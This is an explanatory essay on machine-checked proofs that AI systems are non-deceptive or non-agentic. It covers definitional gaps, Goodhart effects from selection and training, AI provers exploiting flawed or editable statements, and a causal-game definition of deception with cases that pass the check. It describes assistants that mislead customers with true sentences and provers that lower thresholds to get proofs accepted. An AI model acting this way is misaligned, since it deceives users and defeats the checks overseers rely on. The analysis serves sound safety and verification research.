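# Safety proofs that rest on a flawed definition: how to find the gap and how much to trust the proof

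## What a proof of non-deception or non-agency shows, and what it leaves open

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system has a stated property, for example that a program never writes outside its own memory. Some AI safety researchers want to apply it to AI systems, so that people could rule out a kind of bad behaviour before relying on a system. Such a proof might cover non-deception (the system does not mislead people) or non-agency (the system does not pursue goals of its own). But "deception" and "agent" are ordinary words, and a theorem can only be about mathematical objects, so somebody first has to choose a mathematical condition, the formal definition, to stand in for the word. The intended concept is what people mean by the word before anyone formalises it, including the harms they want to rule out.

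Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether an insurance company may let an AI assistant answer its customers' questions. The developer sends her a file containing a proof that the assistant is not deceptive. She runs the file through Lean, a program that checks proofs, and Lean reports no errors. Claims roughly like this already exist. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), for example, encodes alignment properties (properties of an AI that acts as people want it to) in Lean and offers the result as "machine-checked" guarantees.

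To get from the file to a decision, the reviewer needs an argument with three steps:

1. The model of the assistant meets D, the formal definition of non-deception. The developer has proved this.
2. Whatever meets D is non-deceptive in the sense that matters.
3. So the assistant is non-deceptive.

Step 2 is the adequacy premise. The file contains no proof of it, and it is hard to see how any file could, because "non-deceptive in the sense that matters" is not a formal expression. The developer could formalise that phrase as a second definition, D′, and prove that everything meeting D also meets D′, but the reviewer would then have to ask whether D′ captures what the phrase means. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) opens by quoting the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked someone offering a precise definition of an intuitive notion, "How do you intend to show that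 they are the same?"

D can be much too strict and still support the conclusion, so the reviewer does not need it to match the intended concept exactly. The two can disagree in two directions, and all the cases where they disagree make up the definitional gap. If D rejects a harmless assistant, the developer loses a product, but the adequacy premise can still be true. If D admits an assistant that misleads people, that assistant is a false pass, and one false pass makes the premise false. A proof of non-agency has the same structure and the same weakness.

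### What "checked" means

Lean is a proof assistant, software that uses a small program called the kernel to check each step of a proof written in a formal language. The rest of Lean is large and helps people and AI models find proofs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust that part, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof wherever it came from.

A finite proof can cover an unlimited number of conversations. The usual method is to find an invariant, which is a property that holds in every starting state of the program, is preserved by every step, and rules out a violation. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes this method for safety proofs in general. Each of these three facts concerns a single state or step, so the prover (the person or program that produces the proof) can establish it from the code without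 running anything. It then follows by induction on the number of steps that the program never reaches a violation. Testing can't show this, because a finite list of passed tests doesn't rule out a violation on the next input.

When Lean marks a theorem as proved, its kernel has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes stricter checks for readers who doubt a proof's source, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. A reader can print the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes any step the prover assumed without proof, and can replay the stored proof through the kernel. At the strictest level, someone the reader trusts writes the theorem statement in a separate "challenge" file. A tool called comparator then builds the untrusted proof in a sealed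 environment, checks it again, optionally with an independent checker as well, and confirms that the proved statement matches the challenge. Rute (2025) had asked for much the same arrangement on Lean's chat forum, with one party writing the reference theorem and an untrusted agent supplying the proof.

Several assumptions remain even then, including that the statement in the challenge file contains no human error or misleading presentation. This has to be assumed because, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it, the kernel "only checks proofs, not statements". The S-two paper points out that if someone defines multiplication wrongly in Lean, a theorem that x times y equals y times x shows only that the operation they defined is commutative.

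People who work with these tools therefore check the proof and the meaning of the theorem separately. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematical texts into Lean. Lean's kernel checks the formal text, and a separate judge checks that the formal theorem states exactly the original one, with no added assumptions or dropped conditions. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that helps people check the meaning. Starting from a chosen theorem, it discards everything that only the proof uses and keeps the definitions that can change what the theorem means. The insurance reviewer can read that shorter list and leave the proof to Lean.

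### Four ways for the conclusion to fail

Suppose the developer's idea of non-deception is that the assistant asserts a sentence only when it gives the sentence a probability of at least 0.9. In symbols, for every sentence s:

$$\text{Asserts}(s) \rightarrow P(s) \geq 9/10$$

Here are four invented stories in which Lean accepts the file and the assistant still deceives customers.

The proof itself may contain an error. An AI prover could find a bug in the kernel, use it to derive a contradiction, and then derive the non-deception theorem, since in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Something close to this happened in July 2026. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers,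 that exploited a kernel bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plainly false statement, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. Some kernel bugs also get past comparator unless an external checker runs too, according to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference. A second checker helps but doesn't guarantee that a proof is sound. The Lean Language Reference records one bogus proof that was also accepted by nanoda, an independent implementation of the kernel. Still, the reviewer has better tools against this failure than against any other, because she can run the same proof through as many checkers as she likes.

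The formal statement does not match what its author meant. The developer stores the threshold 9/10 as a whole number, and Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so the threshold becomes 0. The theorem then requires each asserted sentence to have a probability of at least zero, which is true for any assistant, including one that lies constantly. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) lists common forms of this mismatch: an omitted hypothesis, a wrong encoding of a type or function, and a conclusion weaker than the intended one. The proof checker accepts the proof in all of these cases.

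The mathematical model can differ from the running system. Suppose the developer proves the theorem about the assistant as a fixed function from questions to answers. The insurance company then connects the assistant to a memory file and adds a second program that shortens its answers and sometimes cuts out the word "not". The theorem does not cover that program. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which uses Lean for part of a safety argument about AI agents, states that Lean's acceptance covers the derivation and that applying the result to a deployed system takes further assumptions, which the paper declares.

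A definition can say what its author meant and still fail to capture deception. Suppose the threshold in D really is 9/10, the proof is valid, and the model matches the running system in every detail. A customer whose policy doesn't cover flooding asks whether it does. The assistant answers, "Your policy covers water damage from burst pipes," because customers who hear that sentence tend to renew. The sentence is true and the assistant gives it a probability of 0.99, so it meets D. But it misleads the customer, who leaves believing that she has flood cover.

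The subject here is the last story, which can look like the mistake with the whole-number threshold. You can tell them apart by showing the case to the developer who wrote the definition. A developer who sees the threshold of 0 will say he never meant that, and he can correct the file from his notes. A developer who sees the flood answer meant exactly what he wrote, so his notes won't help him. He has to decide whether the answer counts as deception and, if it does, what else he has left out.

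Kang and Kim reach a similar list through logic. For a safety proof accepted by a checker to guarantee that the deployed system is safe, they write, the checker must be sound, the underlying theory must be consistent, the definitions must be adequate and the model must fit the system. They split the error in the proof into the first two conditions, and their third covers both the slip in the statement and the inadequate definition. They also point out that soundness and consistency are mathematical claims of the same logical form as the safety theorem, while adequacy of the definitions and fit of the model are "questions of another kind". More theorem-proving can reduce doubt about a checker, but it is much less clear that it can reduce doubt about a definition.

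### Correct with respect to a model

Brian Cantwell Smith made the general argument before Lean existed, in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen, and radar signals were bouncing off it. Smith argued that a proof that the station's program was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

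Smith argued that a programmer starts from a model of the world that leaves out some details. She uses the model's terms to write a specification, which describes the behaviour she wants, and a program, which describes how to produce it. A proof of correctness shows that anything that obeys the program satisfies the specification. This is a relation between two formal descriptions, and Smith wanted computer scientists to call it "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". The proof doesn't show whether the model fits the world. The designers at Thule left the rising moon out of their model, so a specification written from that model would have left it out too. Smith argued that simulation doesn't solve this problem, because a simulation also runs inside the model.

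Two of his examples matter for definitions. In one, the specification asks for two numbers A and B whose product is C, and a provably correct program, given 14, returns 1 and 14. The author wanted proper factors but forgot to say so. If he adds that neither number may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14. In the other, a buyer writes a contract for a refrigerator, requiring an inside temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, at most 200 watts, and half a cubic metre of space. The buyer means every clause, but "a deliciously cool plastic bag" might satisfy them all. A good refrigerator can also fail the contract, as when a customer puts a toaster inside and complains that it no longer meets the temperature clause.

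Smith thought the proofs had some value, because trying to construct one forces people to spell out their model, and they often find bugs on the way. He put the limit of verification at programs of several hundred lines, and people have since verified far larger ones, but his argument about specifications does not depend on program size. However, he treats two problems as one, and the insurance reviewer should keep them separate. At Thule, the model left out part of the world. In the flood example, the model is complete, including the customer and what she will believe. The problem there is which of the modelled facts D counts as deception, and a better model would not fix it.

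Engineers distinguish between specification, verification and validation. Specification is defining the behaviour they want from a system. Verification is showing that the system meets the specification, and validation is finding out whether the specification and the finished system serve the needs of the user or of society. A machine-checked proof of non-deception is an unusually strong form of verification, but checking the adequacy premise is part of validation.

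### Why these two words are hard

If a developer adjusts a system until it provably meets a formal definition of non-deception, the system is more likely to fall into a gap in that definition than it would be by accident. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that once people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure. A hospital that has to report how long patients wait after admission to the emergency room, for example, can improve its figures by leaving them in the ambulance. The formal definition is also a measure, with two values, pass and fail, and the developer has made passing the target.

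For some properties this hardly matters, because the definition is so good. A program sorts a list correctly, for example, if each item in its output is no larger than the next and the output is a rearrangement of the input. If the definition omits the second condition, it has a gap, and a program that always returns an empty list is a false pass. But everybody who sees the empty list agrees that it is wrong, and adding the missing condition closes the gap for good. Smith explains such easy cases by saying that the subject matter of mathematics already consists of models and abstract structures, so a definition can match it closely. He thought formal modelling was most likely to succeed where the relevant objects and relations are regular and clearly marked, as with warehouse inventories or flight paths into an airport, and much less likely to succeed in situations "involving intentional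 human agency".

Deception is harder to define than sorting. Whether a list is sorted depends only on the list, but an honest salesman and a crooked one can say the same sentence, so the words alone don't settle whether either deceived anyone. A definition of deception has to include what the speaker believes, what the speaker wants and what the listener comes to think. For an AI system, the first two are disputed even before anyone tries to formalise them. People also disagree about which cases count as deception, such as a bluff at poker, a tactful silence, or a true answer chosen because the listener will misread it. Everyone would reject a definition of sorting that lets a program always return an empty list, but many of the cases used to test a definition of deception have no such agreed answer.

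With agency, the disagreement starts even earlier, over what the candidate agent is. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but people differ on whether it has a goal in any meaningful sense. A language model that answers one question and stops may not look like an agent. The same model, with the same weights, looks much more like one when it runs in a loop with a memory file and a web browser. So a proof of non-agency holds relative to a choice of where the system ends, which variables describe it and what would count as a goal. That choice, the frame, is part of the definition, and the developer makes it before Lean can check anything.

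## How a gap in the definition comes to be exploited

Two assistants can satisfy the same formal definition and still deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how they were chosen. A gap in the definition that hardly matters for a system picked at random can make the proof worthless for one that a developer selected.

Take a pool of 1,000 candidate assistants, 100 of which deceive customers. The formal definition D catches 95 of those 100 and passes all 900 honest assistants, so 905 pass and five of them are false passes. If the developer picks a passing assistant at random, the chance that it is deceptive is

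$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90} = \frac{0.005}{0.905} \approx 0.55\%$$

D has cut the risk from one in ten to about one in 180, which is a good result.

But developers don't usually pick at random. This one goes on making candidates until he has 1,000 that pass, counts how many customers each persuades to renew, and keeps the best seller. Assume that every false pass outsells every honest assistant, because it can hint at flood cover that the customer doesn't have. Then he keeps a deceptive assistant whenever the 1,000 contain at least one, and the probability of that is

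$$1 - \left(\frac{900}{905}\right)^{1000} \approx 99.6\%$$

D is as accurate as before. On average, the 1,000 passing assistants include five or six that should have failed, and sorting by renewals puts those five or six at the top.

### What the 99.6% depends on

The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent, that D always misses 5% of deceptive systems, that every false pass outsells every honest assistant, and that the developer keeps only the best. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time. When false passes have a smaller advantage, sales in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the advantage is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations.

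| Assumption changed | Chance that the developer keeps a deceptive assistant |
|---|---|
| None | 99.6% |
| 100 passing candidates | 43% |
| 10 passing candidates | 5.4% |
| D catches 99% of deceptive systems | 67% |
| D catches 99.9% of deceptive systems | 11% |
| False passes sell better by 3 standard deviations | 87% |
| False passes sell better by 2 standard deviations | 46% |
| False passes sell better by 1 standard deviation | 9% |
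| False passes sell no better | 0.55% |
| Developer picks at random from the 100 best sellers | 5.5% |

The risk depends most on how much deception helps an assistant sell. If it doesn't help, the risk stays at 0.55% however long the developer searches, and if it hurts sales, searching lowers the risk. An advantage of one standard deviation is modest, since a false pass then outsells a randomly chosen honest assistant only about three times in four, but it makes the risk about fifteen times what it was for a random pick.

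The risk also depends on how independent the candidates are. If all 1,000 are slight variants of one model, they may all share the flaw or all lack it, and in that extreme case the risk falls back to 0.55%.

Bell curves are a mild case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure M that equals the true goal G plus an error, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the error follows a bell curve. When large errors are so much more common that the error has a thicker tail than the goal, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. The developer who searches hardest for a high M then gets a worse assistant than one who stopped early.

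Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so a developer cannot know where to stop. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. That conclusion also rests on claims about how capable agents behave, but the narrower point about the breaking point applies here. The table gives exact risks only because it assumes a known miss rate, and a developer can measure D's miss rate only on systems already recognised as deceptive.

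### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Selection pressure is how strongly a process favours whatever passes the test and scores well. When it makes false passes more likely, the result is definitional Goodharting, which can happen through several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and who permits whatever scores above some threshold on M. The paper distinguishes four ways M and G can diverge.

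In regressional Goodhart, the measure M is the goal G plus noise, so anyone who selects for a high M also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest players will tend to be good, but less good than their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. A wind gauge that reads correctly in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits. A pass/fail definition has no extreme values, but the developer's sales figures do, and the sellers with the highest figures may use tactics that nobody considered when writing D.

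Causal Goodhart happens when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. In the most direct version, metric manipulation, a teacher raises pupils' grades without increasing what they know.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect in this category, named after a story they call "supposed", in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A critic argued in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful. This breadth is a problem for safety proofs because the label covers both a system that games its checker and a company that games its regulator, which need different remedies.

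### Training or selecting a system against the checker

A developer can use D as a filter, as in the calculation, or build it into training. Suppose he rewards the assistant for renewals and penalises it for asserting anything to which it gives a probability below 0.9. Training then makes plain lies rarer, but it makes true sentences that leave a false impression more common, because they escape the penalty and still sell policies. After enough training, one should expect answers roughly like the flood answer. If the developer measured D's 95% catch rate on systems that nobody had trained against D, that figure no longer applies.

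The gap can be exploited without anyone intending it. The developer wants an assistant that sells and passes the check, and the exploitation can happen even if the assistant has no information about the checker.

Filtering finished systems produces mostly regressional failures, and long training adds extremal ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned stand-in for human judgement, describes a possible causal failure. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the stand-in may learn to reward length. Optimisation would then produce longer answers that are no better.

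Exploiting a gap requires intent only in the adversarial case, where the system works out how the checker operates and uses that knowledge. *Scaling Laws* judged its own models too weak to do this and warned that its findings might not hold for models that could. That judgement was about the models of 2022, and a reviewer shouldn't apply it to current ones.

### A prover that searches for a provable definition

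Defining deception is hard, so a developer may ask an AI prover both to formalise "the assistant is not deceptive" and to prove it. The prover tries one formalisation after another until a proof goes through, which tends to produce a definition that rules out little. If D₁ is stricter than D₂, then every system that meets D₁ also meets D₂, but some systems may meet D₂ and fail D₁, so the weaker definition is more likely to yield a proof. This can happen without any intent to mislead, and the prover's only instruction may have been to produce a file that Lean accepts.

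AI provers are now good enough to make this a practical worry. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two of them, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard competition for university students. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated seven target theorems from two research papers into Lean and proved them. Including supporting results, it proved 258 lemmas and theorems. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

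Open problems are harder. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 conjectures, mostly from the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were still open in August 2026. The models had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the others resolved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra's total rose to five, including a disproof of a conjecture from 1931. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted entries in a public register of AI work on Erdős problems up to the end of June 2026 and found more cases of formalisation and of literature search than of AI working alone on a solution.

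A prover can do a great deal with a statement it is given, but that statement may be slightly wrong. The best-documented case of this is Erdős problem 124. One Friday night in November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev started the prover Aristotle on several open problems and went to bed. Alexeev writes in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that he woke to an email reporting that Aristotle had resolved number 124, which Erdős had listed as open in two collections in 1997.

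Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on Lean's chat forum whether the solution to Erdős problem 124 by Harmonic's AI, Aristotle, was a big deal. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, answered that Erdős had asked two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version, from a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three colleagues, appears to be still open. Erdős changed the conditions when he restated the problem a year later. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, so that the problem followed from a known result.

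Aristotle didn't choose the easier version, which a human had written nearly thirty years earlier. Alexeev believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the problem on the website. Bloom thought Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, though he called this speculation. The case is evidence of a selection effect. A prover that works through a list of hard-looking problems will succeed most often on the ones that are easier than they look, sometimes because the statement contains a mistake. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is regressional Goodhart, with "Lean accepted a proof" as the proxy for "somebody settled a hard question".

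Alexeev reports other examples of such mistakes, which he found more often than he had expected. The Lean file for problem 480 had m ≠ 0 where it should have had n ≠ 0, and Aristotle found a counterexample that relied on the error. For problem 56, mathematicians had found a real counterexample in 1994 with a parameter equal to 212. Aristotle found a trivial one with parameters around 2, because the statement lacked a hypothesis that everybody had taken for granted. Aristotle also solved problem 728 in January 2026, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that people recognised as solved by an AI system on its own. Tao noted that the original formulation of this problem also had some unwanted "trivial" solutions.

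Problem 741 comes closest to a dispute over a definition, because part of it uses the word "density", which has several precise meanings in number theory. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while it remains open for lower density. A developer who let a prover pick the meaning of "deceptive" in the same way could probably get whichever verdict they wanted.

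In all these cases the prover worked on a flawed statement that a human had supplied or approved. There is less evidence that provers alter statements on their own. Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, briefly mention "formal proof cheating", in which an AI gets its proof by altering axioms or definitions, but they describe no incident. Adamczewski and Bloom list ways for an AI to cheat that their checker blocks: proving a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or adding the result as an axiom. They don't report that any model tried. A post about problem 367, quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, mentions that Alexeev wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". People who use these tools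 take the danger seriously, but we can't infer from their precautions how often provers do this.

Most operators of automated provers guard against this by not letting the prover change the statement it has to prove. The operators of LeanMarathon supply the target statements in a separate file. AlphaProof Nexus, a prover from Google DeepMind, works on Lean files with marked regions that it may edit. According to *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), some of these regions hold proof code, while others hold values inside the statement, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. This freedom is harmless for a mathematical conjecture, since people want to know the answer either way. But if the 9/10 in the developer's definition were in an editable region, the prover could lower it until it could prove the theorem.

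That would be metric manipulation, because the verdict changes while the assistant stays the same. If the developer also rewards the prover for each accepted proof, he creates the conditions for a cobra effect. The insurance reviewer should ask who wrote each definition in the file and whether the prover could change it. Comparator can catch a changed definition only if someone other than the prover wrote the statement it checks against.

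### People who choose the definition

People can do the same thing without a machine. A company might collect ten published definitions of non-deception, test its assistant against each, and publish a proof for one that it meets. If each definition would catch a deceptive assistant with a probability of 95%, and the ten miss independently of each other, a deceptive assistant passes at least one of them with probability

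$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Someone who sees only the published proof will think the figure is 5%. Because real definitions overlap, their failures aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower than if they were. It would still exceed 5% unless all ten definitions missed exactly the same systems.

Some companies might exploit a gap in a definition on purpose, but honest people can do it unintentionally. A researcher writes a definition, her proof fails, and she looks for the reason. She finds that the definition also classifies some harmless remark as harmful, decides that it was too strict, and loosens it. Each such change may be sensible. But when a proof succeeds, she has much less reason to look for a harmful remark that the definition classifies as safe, so over several rounds most of her corrections loosen the definition. A standards committee can also end up with a looser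 definition if its members reject any definition that their existing products fail.

The evidence for this route comes mainly from other fields. Manheim and Garrabrant connect adversarial Goodhart with Campbell's law, a social scientist's observation that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. In their formal models, the regulator chooses its own measure and the other party responds, so the models don't quite cover a developer who has more control because he picks the definition. If he is fooling only himself, metric manipulation is a better description, since he is then both the regulator and the person manipulating the metric.

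### True names

All of this assumes that the definition has a gap. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* that gaps can be avoided. He calls a mathematical formulation of a concept its "true name" if the formulation keeps working however hard anyone optimises against it, and he thinks alignment research needs true names for concepts such as goals and optimisation.

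His example is a piece of secure equipment that leaks a radio signal. The engineers want the signal to reveal nothing about what happens inside, so they design it to have zero correlation with the internal signals. An adversary then recovers information by using more complicated statistics. Suppose, for instance, that the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal is Y = X². The correlation between X and Y is zero because the positive and negative values of X cancel out, but anyone who observes Y = 0 knows that X is 0.

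The engineers should have required zero mutual information, which for two signals is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, so that learning Y doesn't change the probability of any value of X. In the small case it is about 0.92 bits. If it is zero, no method can extract any information about X from Y alone.

One objection is that nobody can confirm zero mutual information in a physical device from a finite number of measurements, and that the true value will almost never be exactly zero. Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. Suppose a proxy û stays within ε of the true value u in every possible case. Let x̂ be the case that maximises û and x* the case that maximises u. Then

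$$u(\hat{x}) \ge \hat{u}(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \ge \hat{u}(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

So someone who optimises the proxy as hard as possible loses at most 2ε. Serious failures happen only when the proxy is good in familiar cases and bad somewhere else.

The reply is correct, but it is less reassuring for a pass/fail definition than for a graded one. A pass/fail verdict on a system is either right or wrong, so a definition can be close to the truth in every case only by being right in every case. D is close only on average. It is right about 99.5% of the candidates in the original pool, but the selection calculation shows that this gives little assurance. The developer could use the bound if he measured how badly each system misleads people and showed that every system meeting D misleads them only slightly.

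Even mutual information depends on which observations are included. Suppose a secret key is one random bit, the equipment's electricity use reveals a second random bit, and the radio signal is 1 exactly when the two bits differ. The radio signal alone has zero mutual information with the key, but an adversary who also reads the electricity meter can work out the key. The engineers' requirement has to cover everything the adversary can observe, taken together.

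Many concepts may have no true name. It is hard to imagine one for "crab" or "ghost". A clean formulation can also miss what people care about. For example, there are precise theories of agents that prove things about their successors, but people want successors that behave well. Defenders of true names answer that concepts often look messy until somebody finds the right formulation. In 1665 "force" was little more than a feeling of pushing and pulling, and people came to trust the modern concept because it relates reliably to mass and acceleration. Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic, calling it practically impossible to capture a developer's intent perfectly in a formal objective. However, their main example is human preferences in general, which are much broader than a single concept.

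Deception probably has both a factual part and a conventional part. Whether a listener ends up with a false belief, and whether the speaker's words caused it, are questions about information and cause that may well have robust formulations. Whether a bluff at poker or a tactful silence counts as deception depends partly on what people have agreed to allow, and there may be no formula behind that agreement.

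Wentworth's "acid test" for a true name is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. For example, if a customer asks an honest assistant whether she has flood cover, people expect that she won't leave with the wrong answer. The definition with the 9/10 threshold fails that test on the first flood question.

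## Checking a proof of non-deception

The definition with the 9/10 threshold leaves out what the customer comes to believe and what the assistant is trying to achieve. Researchers have written a definition that covers both, and it is precise enough for a program to check. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, took it from earlier work by Ward and others and tried it out in two small games. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

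1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false,
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition applies inside a structural causal game, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that show which variables affect which others. Chance sets some variables, the agents' decisions set others, and the rest are scores the agents try to raise. An agent's policy is its rule for making decisions based on what it can see.

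### Reading belief and intention off behaviour

We can't observe an AI system's beliefs directly, so the definition infers them from how an agent would act if it had observed different things. T believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. Suppose a man leaves his umbrella at home. If he would also leave it after seeing a clear sky, but would take it after seeing rain clouds, then by this test he believes it will stay dry. If he never carries an umbrella, then by the same test he has no belief about the rain.

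The test for intention works similarly. S intends an outcome if S would be willing to switch to another policy if that outcome were guaranteed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect.

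Ward and colleagues could apply this test to GPT-4 because it needs only behaviour. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to him, which seems right. The test seems to fail in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The extra sentence probably alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating. They prove that the behavioural test agrees with an agent's own reasons when the agent responds optimally to every change in its circumstances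 and changes policy only when the new one is strictly better. Language models meet these conditions only approximately, at best.

### The war game

In the main example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which it is, but T doesn't. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T scores 1 if it attacks a weak S or spares a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S scores 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 if S defends when strong or retreats when weak.

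Suppose T attacks whenever S retreats and never when S defends. An honest S defends when strong and retreats when weak. A strong S then scores 3, but a weak one scores only 1, because T attacks it. If S always defends, a weak S gives up the point for its preferred action and avoids the attack, so it scores 2. On average:

$$\text{always defend: } 0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2.9 \qquad \text{honest: } 0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$$

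So S always defends. T cannot do better by changing its policy, because a defending S is strong nine times in ten. T's average score is 0.9, and it would be 1 against an honest S.

When S is weak, all three clauses hold for the proposition "S is strong". T does not attack. It would also not have attacked if it had observed that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak, so T believes that S is strong, which is false. The test for intention is whether S would switch to the honest policy if T's decision were fixed at "don't attack". S would switch, because honesty would then earn 3 whichever type S is, while always defending would earn 2.9. Finally, S has observed that it is weak and does not believe that it is strong.

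### The check and the shield

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that takes a game, the players' policies, a reference policy and a proposition. It checks every setting, meaning every way chance can turn out (the war game has only two), and reports deception if all three clauses hold in any one setting. They call the check complete and sound because testing every setting finds every case that meets the definition and no others. This is a strong version of step 1 in the insurance reviewer's argument, but it doesn't support step 2, the adequacy premise.

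They then used the check as a shield during training. Training starts from a policy known to be safe. Whenever the program finds a policy that scores better, it runs the check with the current policy as the reference. If the new policy passes, it replaces the current one and becomes the next reference.

They compared the shield with an older method, path-specific objectives, which removes the arrow from S's decision to T's decision during training, so that S has no reason to influence T. In the war game, S learned to deceive without either method and learned the best honest policy with either one. In the second game, S sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal, and T bets on the number. S scores when T bets correctly, but one time in ten it would score more from a particular wrong bet. S learned to report the true number with the shield, but it learned nothing with path-specific objectives,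 because it could score only by influencing T.

This work, presented in 2023 as a proof of concept, is now dated. Each game lasts one move, and T's policy never changes. The program has to go through every setting, which was expected to become impractical in larger problems, and the shield needs a safe policy to start from. The definition is still more useful than the experiments because people who want to prove non-deception need something like it.

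### Invented cases that get past the check

In each of the four constructed cases below, S misleads T but still passes the check. The first two cases result from gaps in the definition, and the other two from inputs that someone has to choose before running the check.

**(a) A payment for defending.** A sponsor pays a weak S 1.1 whenever it defends, on top of the original scores. A weak S that defends now gets 3.1, so always defending earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3.1 = 3.01. With T again held at "don't attack", the honest policy earns 3.00, so S prefers to keep defending. Clause 1 therefore fails and the check passes S. But T sees the same move as before, makes the same mistake and loses the same 0.1 on average. Any payment above 1 has this effect.

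The shield would select this policy. It starts from honesty, which still earns 2.8 because T attacks a weak S that retreats. It then finds that always defending earns 3.01, checks that policy, and accepts it. Something similar could happen to the insurance assistant if its training also rewarded short answers. With a large enough reward for brevity, the assistant would say "Your policy covers water damage from burst pipes" even to a customer who was certain to renew.

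S has two motives for defending, the payment and preventing the attack, and either would be enough without the other. A supporter of the definition can reply that S defends for the money, so T's mistake is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car, and not deception. But Bob gains nothing from the wrecked car, whereas S gains 2 when T doesn't attack. Ward and colleagues have a later version of the test for agents with several motives, such as a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to pay less tax. Under this version, an agent intends a set of outcomes if guaranteeing all of them would make another policy at least as good, and guaranteeing only some of them would not. In case (a), a weak S that is guaranteed both the 1.1 and no attack gets 4.1 by retreating and 3.1 by defending. Neither guarantee alone would make retreating as good as defending, so S does intend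 to prevent the attack under the later test.

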